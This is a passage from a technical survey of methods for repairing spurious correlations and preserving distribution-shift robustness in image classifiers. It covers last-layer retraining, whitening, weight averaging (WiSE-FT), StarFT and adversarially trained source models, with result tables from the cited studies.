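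Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the collection have a coloured patch on the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

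| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that retraining raised accuracy from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent for the group that had been worst beforehand. Benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, at 77.7 per cent, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points rather than 21.

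It is also unclear how much the patches had contributed to the original network's errors. A patch shortcut should have made it classify malignant lesions as benign, but it was no less accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without. Its low accuracy on both may have more to do with the training set, which had over seven times as many benign lesions as malignant ones. After retraining, the network seemed to recognise malignant lesions better with pasted patches than without, perhaps because the new final layer responded to traces of the pasting.

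The more useful evidence from Le and colleagues comes from single neurons. On the skin images, DFR gave zero weight to 96 per cent of the features, including neurons that responded only to patches. Some of the neurons it kept responded only to lesions, but others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one. A new final layer can change the weight of such a neuron but cannot separate its response to lesions from its response to patches. The researchers show only a few such neurons, and warn that their maps of what activates a neuron may be inaccurate.

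A network can also lose core information before its final layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) tried to recover it by collecting features from every layer, using balanced data to select the most useful ones, and training a new classifier on those. Compared with their own run of DFR, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0 to 88.6 per cent on CelebA and from 67.3 to 69.7 on a set of skin images, but fell from 92.8 to 90.9 on Waterbirds. The gain on the skin images is about as large as the variation between runs, and the CelebA result is close to the 88.3 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last layer's features alone. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so these networks seem to lose little useful information before the final layer.

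ImageNet networks also tend to classify objects by texture when it conflicts with shape, and retraining the final layer only partly corrects this. On test images with such conflicts, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised the figure to 34.0 per cent by retraining its final layer on ImageNet pictures whose original textures had been replaced. A network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4 per cent. The frozen features evidently contained some information about shape, but not enough to make it the main cue.

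### Why a linear layer prefers shortcuts

If the features include the bird, the final layer's preference for the background needs its own explanation. In the earlier calculation about memorising counterexamples, relying on the background was cheap because that feature varied so much. Holstege and colleagues derive this cost as follows. Suppose a final layer with weights w gives an example with features x the score wᵀx. With labels y of 1 or −1 and a penalty of strength τ on large weights, training minimises

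(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ wᵀxᵢ)) + τ Σₖ wₖ²

A feature with large values can change the score a lot with only a small weight, which keeps the penalty on weights low. Even without that penalty, training favours small weights when a linear classifier can get every training example right.

To compare features of different sizes, measure each one in its own standard deviations. Suppose the features average zero and are uncorrelated, and feature k has variance λₖ. Define

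zₖ = xₖ / √λₖ and vₖ = √λₖ · wₖ

Then wₖxₖ = vₖzₖ, so every score stays the same. But wₖ² = vₖ²/λₖ, so the penalty becomes

τ Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

vₖ measures how much the score changes when feature k changes by one standard deviation. If the background feature has a variance of 25 and the bird feature a variance of 1, setting v to 1 adds 1/25 = 0.04 to the penalty for the background feature and 1 for the bird feature. Real features are correlated, so the full derivation first rotates the axes to the directions in which the data vary independently (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix), then applies the formula to those directions.

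Suppose the background and the bird both indicate the correct label on every training image, and each cue has a value of +1 or −1 when measured in its own standard deviations. To give every example a score of 1 on the correct side, the classifier needs v_background + v_bird = 1. The solution with the smallest weights on the unscaled features has v_background = 25/26 ≈ 0.96 and v_bird = 1/26 ≈ 0.04, so the classifier follows the background whenever the two cues disagree.

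Whitening means training the final layer on z instead of x. The penalty is then Σ vₖ², which penalizes every direction equally, so the classifier in the example gives each cue a weight of 0.5. Counterexamples can then shift weight towards the bird cue.

Holstege and colleagues simulate data with a core feature that matches the label apart from a little noise, a spurious feature that is five times as large and matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and more noise features than examples. They prove that as the dataset grows, the whitened classifier's weights on the core and spurious features approach those of a least-squares regression of the label on these two features. With the simulation's settings, those weights are 0.97 for the core feature and 0.004 for the spurious one. Even with a size of 5, the spurious feature adds only about 0.02 to the score.

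A regression weight reflects how well a feature predicts the label, whatever the feature's size. Whitening should therefore help when a model relies on a shortcut because it is large, but not when the shortcut is the better predictor in the training data. In the earlier cat and dog example, the setting was right 90 per cent of the time and the animal signal only 80, so regression would also give the setting more weight.

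On real benchmarks, Holstege and colleagues fitted linear probes to networks already fine-tuned on the target data. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also raised it significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, although it did shift the classifier towards lower-variance features. This may be because negation words are not an especially large feature in BERT, and because a model may need them to judge some contradictions. Results were similar with newer networks.

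Standardisation, a common step that scales each feature separately to a variance of 1, is no substitute for whitening because it leaves the features correlated. Many weakly varying features that all respond to the background can still add up to a direction with a large variance. On Waterbirds, whitening beat standardisation by 23.6 points, which means that standardisation did about ten points worse than no preprocessing.

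Whitening needs no group labels, but it needs a good estimate of how the features vary together. When there are about as many features as examples, some directions seem to have almost no variance, and whitening magnifies their noise until the classifier can use it to memorise the training set. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem with a standard correction to the estimated variances. Adding whitening to DFR improved results on Waterbirds but had no significant effect on CelebA or MultiNLI, where DFR had already moved the classifier away from the largest features.

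### Repair when the groups are unknown

DFR needs someone to name the spurious feature and label it in the balanced data. Several methods try to find the counterexamples from a model's own mistakes. Just Train Twice trains one model, notes which training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples repeated. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) keeps part of the training data aside and retrains only the final layer on it, giving example i a weight proportional to

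β · exp(−γ p̂ᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first model gave to the correct class, β makes up for differences in class size, and γ sets how much mistakes count. With γ = 4, an example whose correct class got a probability of 5 per cent counts about 37 times as much as one that got 95 per cent.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the final layer on held-out data gave large gains when the groups were more evenly mixed than in the training set, but no improvement over standard training when the mix was the same. Hill and colleagues had first suspected that retraining helps because the first model has not seen the held-out examples. A long-trained network can squeeze the features of each class almost to a single point on its training data but not on new data, so held-out data might train a fairer final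 layer. Their experiments did not support this, and the squeezing did not seem to happen within the usual training time. They conclude that AFR works mainly because its weights make the groups more balanced without requiring group labels.

Researchers usually still use group labels to tune methods described as working "without group labels", choosing settings such as γ on a validation set that has them. Kirichenko and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 81.1 per cent on CelebA for Just Train Twice tuned in this way. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, instead tuned it by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels. They got 71.2 per cent on Waterbirds and 48.3 per cent on CelebA, where the result was worse than standard training.

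Even a developer with group labels may not have labels for every group that matters. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group for which omission from Group DRO has one of two results. Either standard training already achieves the lowest possible worst-group loss on the remaining groups, or Group DRO could choose a solution with a higher loss on the omitted group than standard training. With two groups, this follows because standard training has the lowest possible average loss, so any model with a lower loss on the known group must have a higher loss on the other. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group would have a higher loss.

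Their own method, MARLA, makes a limited correction to the final layer:

1. Train a model on 80 per cent of the training data, and use it to compute class probabilities for the other 20 per cent.
2. Weight each held-out example in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability of its correct class.
3. Find the k directions in which the weighted features vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the class scores that uses only those k directions, and leave everything else unchanged.

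After normalisation, these weights are the same as AFR's without the factor for class size. The main difference from AFR is that this method adjusts the scores using only a few directions in the features. The adjusted scores are f(x) + AᵀVᵀe(x), where f(x) is the original scores, e(x) the features and V the chosen directions. Only the small matrix A is trained, and it starts at zero, so the scores are initially the same as after standard training.

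These are the worst-group accuracies that Gourabathina and colleagues report when nobody uses group labels, even for tuning:

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | DFR | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 69.7 |

MARLA had the highest score on five of the study's seven datasets, which also included chest X-rays and hospital records. Waterbirds is a poor test of repair without group labels, as DFR's results on it show. Its usual validation set already splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so a method that trains or tunes on it benefits from that balance without seeing any group labels. On CelebA, whose validation set is as skewed as its training set, DFR without group labels scores almost 15 points below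 the 88.3 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues got with them. MARLA closes more than half of that gap.

Restricting the correction to a few directions seems to matter. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the correction change the whole final layer, accuracy fell from 90.1 to 82.0 per cent on Waterbirds and from 75.3 to 56.4 per cent on the chest X-rays, and varied much more between runs. The held-out fifth of Waterbirds has only about 11 pictures of waterbirds on land, so an unrestricted layer can easily fit details of those few pictures.

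They also tested the case where developers know only some of the groups, by revealing one identity at a time on CivilComments and measuring the worst result across all identities. Standard training scored 48.0 per cent. Group DRO scored 66.7 and MARLA 66.1 when the known identity was "Black"; 62.9 and 66.8 when it was "LGBTQ"; and 63.3 and 65.2 when it was "Muslim". The differences between the two methods are mostly within the variation between runs. Group DRO beat standard training by 15 to 19 points despite the missing groups, so the harm that the theorem allows did not show up in these scores. Learning not to treat one identity as a sign of toxicity may carry over to others.

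MARLA depends on the first model's mistakes being informative, but mislabelled examples also get low probabilities and therefore high weights. Since the method changes only the final scores, it cannot supply a core feature the network never learned.

### When balancing the classes backfires

A simpler approach is to balance the classes, which needs only class labels. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned pre-trained networks with three versions of class balancing. Subsetting discards examples from the larger class, upsampling draws the smaller class more often, and upweighting gives the smaller class more weight in the loss.

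On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting at first improved accuracy on the worst group, but with longer training that accuracy collapsed to about the level without balancing. CelebA has 5.7 times as many dark-haired people as blond ones, so upsampling shows the network each blond man 5.7 times as often as each dark-haired person. LaBonte and colleagues think the network memorises the few pictures of blond men. They trained about three times as long as usual on CelebA, and stopping at the right moment seems to prevent the collapse.

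Subsetting avoids the repetition. On CelebA it keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the training set from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent, which improved worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy. The larger class there, landbirds, includes a small group, landbirds on water, which subsetting cuts from 184 to about 56.

LaBonte and colleagues got better results on two of the three datasets by discarding only part of the larger class, then upsampling the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 81.1 per cent with two landbirds kept for each waterbird, and on a four-group version of CivilComments, 77.6 per cent with a ratio of three to one. On CelebA, plain subsetting remained the best, at 74.1 per cent. On all three datasets, choosing the method by its accuracy on the worst class led to the same choice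 as using group labels.

These details also affect whether a larger source model helps. With suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted every training example. With no balancing or the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments.

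## How much robustness is lost in fine-tuning?

Full fine-tuning changes the source model's features, so the model can lose robustness it had before. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) measured this drop in robustness on a large CLIP model. Without adaptation, the model classified 76.6 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly and averaged 73.4 per cent on five shifted versions of ImageNet. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy to 86.2 per cent but lowered its average on the shifted versions to 68.6 per cent.

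The size of the loss depends on how far the new images are from ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 70.5 to 76.8 per cent on ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set. It fell from 89.0 to 79.8 per cent on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, and from 77.7 to 65.4 per cent on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain such losses with a network of two linear layers. The first layer, a matrix B from pre-training, turns an input x into features Bx. The second has weights v and gives the output vᵀBx. Fine-tuning usually starts with a new final layer, so v is random or zero and the output is far off at first. With squared loss, a training example with correct answer y changes B by a multiple of

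(y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ

The part in brackets is the error. While it is large, fine-tuning can change the features a lot, even if they were already good and only the final layer was wrong. As in the linear argument about bias transfer, the factor xᵀ limits these changes to directions that occur in the target data. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. The final layer adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

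Suppose x₁ measures the shape of a wing in a photograph and x₂ measures the same shape in a drawing. Pre-training has produced one feature, x₁ + x₂, which weights them equally. The correct output for the new task is twice this feature. The target data contain only photographs, so x₂ is always 0. The final layer has a single weight, which starts at 0.

Linear probing raises this weight to 2. The output is then 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is also correct for drawings. Full fine-tuning raises both the final weight and the feature's weight on x₁. With very small steps, it ends with a final weight of about 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. The output for photographs is then correct, at 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 times x₁, but the output for drawings is only 1.25 times x₂. If the developer does linear probing before full fine-tuning, the error is zero when the second stage begins, so the features don't change.

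Stopping fine-tuning earlier or later would not help. With very small steps, the square of the final weight minus the square of the feature's weight on x₁ stays at 0² − 1² = −1. To get drawings right, the final weight would have to reach 2. The feature's weight on x₁ would then be √5, or about 2.24, and the model's output on photographs would be about 4.47x₁ instead of 2x₁.

The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends this to many features. At every moment of full fine-tuning, the mean squared error under the shift, L, satisfies

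√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features and w\* is the ideal weights of the whole network. φ measures how far the final layer's starting weights are from the ideal ones, and ε measures how far the source features are from ideal. θ is the largest angle between the directions that the source features use and those missing from the target data. σ is small if the shifted inputs barely extend in some direction. The bound guarantees some error when the source features are good but the final layer starts badly. With perfect features, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning has no error under the shift. Kumar and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features, and a developer's features will always be imperfect.

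### Linear probing, full fine-tuning and the two in sequence

Kumar and colleagues then compared the three procedures on ten natural shifts, mostly with CLIP and the self-supervised MoCo as source models. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test sets, average | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
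| Ten shifted test sets, average | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, paintings and clip art | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on STL (similar objects, another collection) | 85.1 | 82.4 | 90.7 |
| Trained on satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 (a close copy of its test set) | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |

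Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely imitate the original test set. Most of the seven-point gap in the averages comes from three tests: the one with sketches, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other five shifts where linear probing won, it led by 2.5 to 6 points.

Two further checks support the theory, though the second does so only partly. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted data itself, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3 per cent, compared with 67.1 for linear probing. They also found that fine-tuning moved the features of animal photographs by an average distance of 0.0188 for ordinary images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small for a theory in which some features don't move at all. When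 linear probing came first, both distances were less than a fifteenth as large.

Freezing the features isn't always safer. With an older version of MoCo, whose features were worse, full fine-tuning got 71 per cent under the shift and linear probing got 66. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a model on six training domains. On unfamiliar data, linear probing had the lowest average accuracy, at 61 per cent, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73 per cent. Freezing also preserves any shortcuts in the features, as the yellow-square experiments showed.

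### Effective robustness during training

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the target data. Their largest models were pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. Effective robustness rose to a peak during fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, none was left on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints. Networks trained from scratch never had a significant amount. The peak was higher for larger models and for models with more varied pre-training data.

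Accuracy on the shifted images kept rising while effective robustness fell, so a developer who stopped when effective robustness peaked would have a less accurate model on both tests. This loss is milder than the one in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where fine-tuned models classified fewer shifted images correctly than linear probes did.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether forgetting causes the decline in effective robustness. When a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69 to 39 per cent. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63 per cent but preserved no more effective robustness. Reusing the source model's final layer made no significant difference, and training on easy and hard examples in various orders did not prevent the decline either.

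Feature distortion cannot fully explain the loss of robustness. CLIP with a newly trained final layer had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, although its features had not changed. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the final layer, ImageNet accuracy rose by almost nine points, but average accuracy over the five shifts fell from 73.4 to 72.6 per cent. Apparently the final layer also learns rules that work on ImageNet but fail elsewhere.

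*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (August 2026) tested another possible cause, the structure of attention, which determines how a vision transformer combines parts of an image. Shifting this structure by half the difference between fine-tuned networks and networks trained by distillation (imitating another network) did not change effective robustness.

### Averaging the old and new weights

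Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple repair called WiSE-FT. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual, then takes a weighted average of each weight before and after:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. For the large CLIP model, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
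|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| New final layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of original and new final layer, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| Average of original and fully fine-tuned model, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Averaging the weights of the original and the fully fine-tuned model gave a model that beat both on both measures. The result is a single network, so it needs no extra computation to run. On satellite images and wildlife photographs, where the original model scored below 30 per cent under the shift, the averaged model still beat the fine-tuned one by 3.5 and 6.2 points, respectively.

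Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts normally gives a network no better than chance. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models probably works because the fine-tuned model started from the original's weights, and accuracy stays high along the whole line between the two sets of weights. The two models also make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues studied this in models with a new final layer, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores for each category. The fine-tuned model had the larger gap between its top two scores on ordinary ImageNet images, while the original had the larger gap on shifted ones, so each tends to determine the combined prediction where it is more accurate.

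Averaging also makes the training settings matter less. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other differed by up to 8 points under the shifts, so a developer could not have chosen between them with ordinary validation data. Trying several values of α, unlike trying several learning rates, requires no new training.

Weight averaging still compares well with later methods. *The Geometry of Robustness* (March 2026) reports that a smaller CLIP model's average accuracy on three distribution shifts was 62.6 per cent before fine-tuning, 60.4 per cent after it, and 66.6 per cent with averaged weights. All three versions had almost zero accuracy against deliberate attacks.

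### Averaging when both models use shortcuts

The original model has never seen the target data, so it cannot have learned a shortcut from them. If it classifies a counterexample correctly by a large enough margin, averaging can correct the fine-tuned model's mistake. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that WiSE-FT also correctly classifies many images that both models get wrong.

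Their explanation is that the two models rely on different shortcuts. Suppose that in the training data dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, the other its shape and fur. The test image is a brown dog on grass:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
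| Model that uses the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but the only evidence they share is the animal's shape, so their average is right. Lin and colleagues proved a version of this for a model with many spurious features, each of which stops matching the label with some probability. They confirmed it on handwritten digits with several spurious colour features, where models trained on the same data relied on different colours and performed better when combined.

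The example needs at least three categories. With two, if both models score the wrong category higher, so does the average of their scores. That covers Waterbirds and the usual hair-colour task on CelebA, where averaging scores can only help with images that one of the two models already gets right. (Averaging the weights of all layers is not exactly the same as averaging scores, so a few exceptions are possible.)

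Averaging the original and fine-tuned models does not counteract a shortcut that both use. The original model may also rely on the shortcut, as CLIP's zero-shot results on Waterbirds suggest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) found further cases on ImageNet, where CLIP's accuracy on pacifiers differed by 62.1 points depending on whether the image included a baby, the spurious cue.

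Even different shortcuts don't cancel if one model is much more confident than the other. In the example, if the first model's scores were more than twice as large, the average would favour the cow. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models are overconfident on shifted images. They fine-tuned with methods that discourage extreme confidence, such as label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct category slightly below 100 per cent. This improved WiSE-FT by about 1.9 points on average over five ImageNet shifts.

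### Larger pre-training datasets and larger losses

A more robust source model also has more to lose. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB from eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tuned each source model on one version, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for all eight. The score for fine-tuning on dataset i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

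RIᵢ = (1/7) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (accuracy on j after fine-tuning − accuracy on j before)

The table gives the average of these scores, in percentage points, for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The "Before" column shows the average accuracy on all eight datasets. AugReg is a recipe of image augmentation and regularisation.

| First pre-training data | Before | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing, then full | Linear probing | WiSE-FT |
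|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, AugReg | 42.7 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | 57.8 | −5.5 | −2.6 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 60.6 | −38.0 | −36.9 | −2.0 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B, two billion captioned images | 61.5 | −38.1 | −37.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 |

After full fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averaged about 23 per cent, roughly half the average of the model trained only on ImageNet-1k. Linear probing before fine-tuning hardly helped. All four models had been trained on ImageNet-1k before the experiment and kept the final layer from that training, so a random final layer cannot have caused the collapse.

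The training settings explain much of this loss. With a different optimiser (AdamW) and a low learning rate, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points instead of 38.1. Hwang and colleagues report that the two caption-trained models still came last for robustness, but they are presumably ranking models by the number of points lost. A drop of 4.8 points leaves the LAION-2B model at 56.7 per cent, far above the ImageNet-1k model's starting score of 42.7 per cent. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuning can easily damage these models than that developers should avoid them.

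Among CLIP models with the smaller ViT-B/32 architecture, the loss from fine-tuning grew with the amount of pre-training data, from 7.3 points for LAION-100M to 23.8 for LAION-400M and 33.0 for LAION-2B. Losses were larger after fine-tuning on a set of car photographs with 196 categories. The LAION-100M model's average on the eight datasets fell from 38.6 to 28.6 per cent, and the LAION-2B model's fell from 48.7 to 4.8. Small target datasets made the problem worse. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, the workshop abstract that first reported the benchmark, described the effect as a general result of rich pre-training data. The full paper limits it to CLIP-type models because the models pre-trained with category labels did not collapse.

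Nobody has yet found the mechanism by which fine-tuning reduces robustness. One layer in the middle of the network changed especially strongly in the caption-trained models, but when Hwang and colleagues froze it, the LAION-2B model's robustness loss increased from 38.1 to 50.1 points. Penalising changes to the weights that had mattered most before fine-tuning reduced the loss to 12.5 points.

### Spurious captions as a constraint

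Most of this evidence concerns drawings, new collections of photographs and other natural shifts. Kumar and colleagues, Andreassen and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues did not use a benchmark with a known spurious correlation. Wortsman and colleagues' closest test used the wildlife photographs, where the background can act as a shortcut. Lin and colleagues' coloured digits are a direct but artificial test of averaging. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested linear probing followed by full fine-tuning on their spurious tint and found that it gave no effective robustness.

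Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, aimed at spurious features directly. Their method fine-tunes CLIP to match each image to a plain caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and adds a constraint:

1. A language model lists cues that could mislead an image classifier, such as backgrounds, and gives phrases for them, such as "in the mountains".
2. The method adds these phrases to the captions.
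3. For each image, the original model and the one in training both compute how well it matches the altered captions of other categories. This gives two sets of probabilities, q̃ᵢ and qᵢ.
4. Training minimises L_C + λ · (1/N) Σ KL(q̃ᵢ ‖ qᵢ).

L_C is the loss for matching images to plain captions, N is the number of images in the batch, and KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are equal. The constraint discourages the model from becoming more responsive to mountains or beaches. λ starts at 0.5 and shrinks during training.

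Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and then tested on Waterbirds zero-shot. FLYP uses the plain captions without the constraint. CaRot also keeps the model close to the original, but without spurious phrases. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four ImageNet shifts | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 87.1 | 25.9 |
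| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 85.6 | 27.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 87.2 | 21.5 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.7 | 89.5 | 27.1 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 90.1 | 40.2 |

FLYP raised accuracy under the ImageNet shifts but lowered it on the worst group of Waterbirds, so a model can improve on drawings or new photographs and still rely on the background. StarFT raised both. The contribution of the spurious phrases is less clear. In a simpler version of StarFT, average accuracy over the ImageNet shifts was 63.2 per cent with plain captions in the constraint, 63.8 with random words added and 64.2 with spurious phrases. Most of the gain over FLYP's 60.6 came from staying close to the original model. The phrases may matter more on Waterbirds, since CaRot, which does not use them, improved accuracy on the worst group only slightly.

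The Waterbirds test measures shortcuts learned from pre-training and from ImageNet. Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune on Waterbirds, so it is unknown whether the constraint would protect a model from a bias in its target data. Even the best score, 40.2 per cent, is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two kinds of bird.

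## Do source models trained to be robust pass that robustness on?

Methods such as StarFT try to preserve whatever robustness a source model already has. Developers can also train a source model to be robust in the first place, most often with adversarial training, a technique from computer security. An attacker who changes the pixels of a photograph slightly, too little for a person to notice, can make an ordinary network misclassify it. In adversarial training, the developer makes such changes to the training images and trains the network to classify them correctly anyway. The weights θ minimise

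E [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an image, y its label and L the loss. The maximum is the loss under the most harmful change within the attacker's budget ε, and in practice developers approximate it with a few gradient steps on the image. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, while an ℓ2 budget limits the total change, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and changed images.

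This kind of robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) compares two networks on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who can shift each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. The ordinary network classified 95.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images and 45.8 per cent of attacked ones correctly. Adversarial training is also often ten or more times slower than ordinary training because it has to search for harmful changes to the images.

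### Accuracy on new tasks

Since adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ImageNet, one might expect it to make a worse source model. Two years before the work on bias transfer, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite. They trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, with and without an attacker, and adapted them to 12 target datasets using ordinary images. For each dataset they chose the best architecture and attack budget, then measured accuracy in ten new runs. These are some of the results, in per cent:

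| Target dataset | Linear probing, ordinary source | Linear probing, robust source | Full fine-tuning, ordinary source | Full fine-tuning, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the average gain in linear probing. They also needed much larger attack budgets than the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspect that image size is the reason. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so each pixel becomes a large block when the image is enlarged for an ImageNet network, and the network loses little by ignoring fine detail. When they shrank the other datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, larger budgets worked well on them too.

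The benefit also depends on the set-up. Shafahi and colleagues trained a new final layer for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-50 and reached 90.5 per cent accuracy with ordinary ImageNet features and 88.3 per cent with robust ones. Their robust network was trained against an ℓ∞ attacker with a single budget, whereas the 2020 study used ℓ2 attackers and picked the best of several budgets. But the ordinary features also did nine points better than in the 2020 study, so that study's 14-point gain on CIFAR-10 is probably not typical.

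### When resistance to attacks survives adaptation

Salman and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered images. Whether the adapted model still resists attacks is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on the choice between linear probing and full fine-tuning. Shafahi and colleagues took adversarially trained CIFAR networks with 17 blocks of layers, reset the last few blocks and retrained those on ordinary images. Resetting only the last blocks did no harm, but accuracy under attack dropped suddenly as they retrained more of the network, which suggests that the robustness comes mainly from the features.

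They then froze the features and trained a new final layer for a different dataset, again on ordinary images. An ordinary source model led to almost zero accuracy under attack in every case. With robust source models, the results in per cent were:

| Source and target | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 17.7 |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 to the other half | 58.5 | 15.9 |
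| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 88.3 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 68.9 | 15.2 |

The ImageNet network itself got about 27 per cent under attack, so the new CIFAR-10 classifier kept most of its robustness without any adversarial training on the target task. (The attacks in the ImageNet rows were weaker, with a budget of 5 out of 255 instead of 8.)

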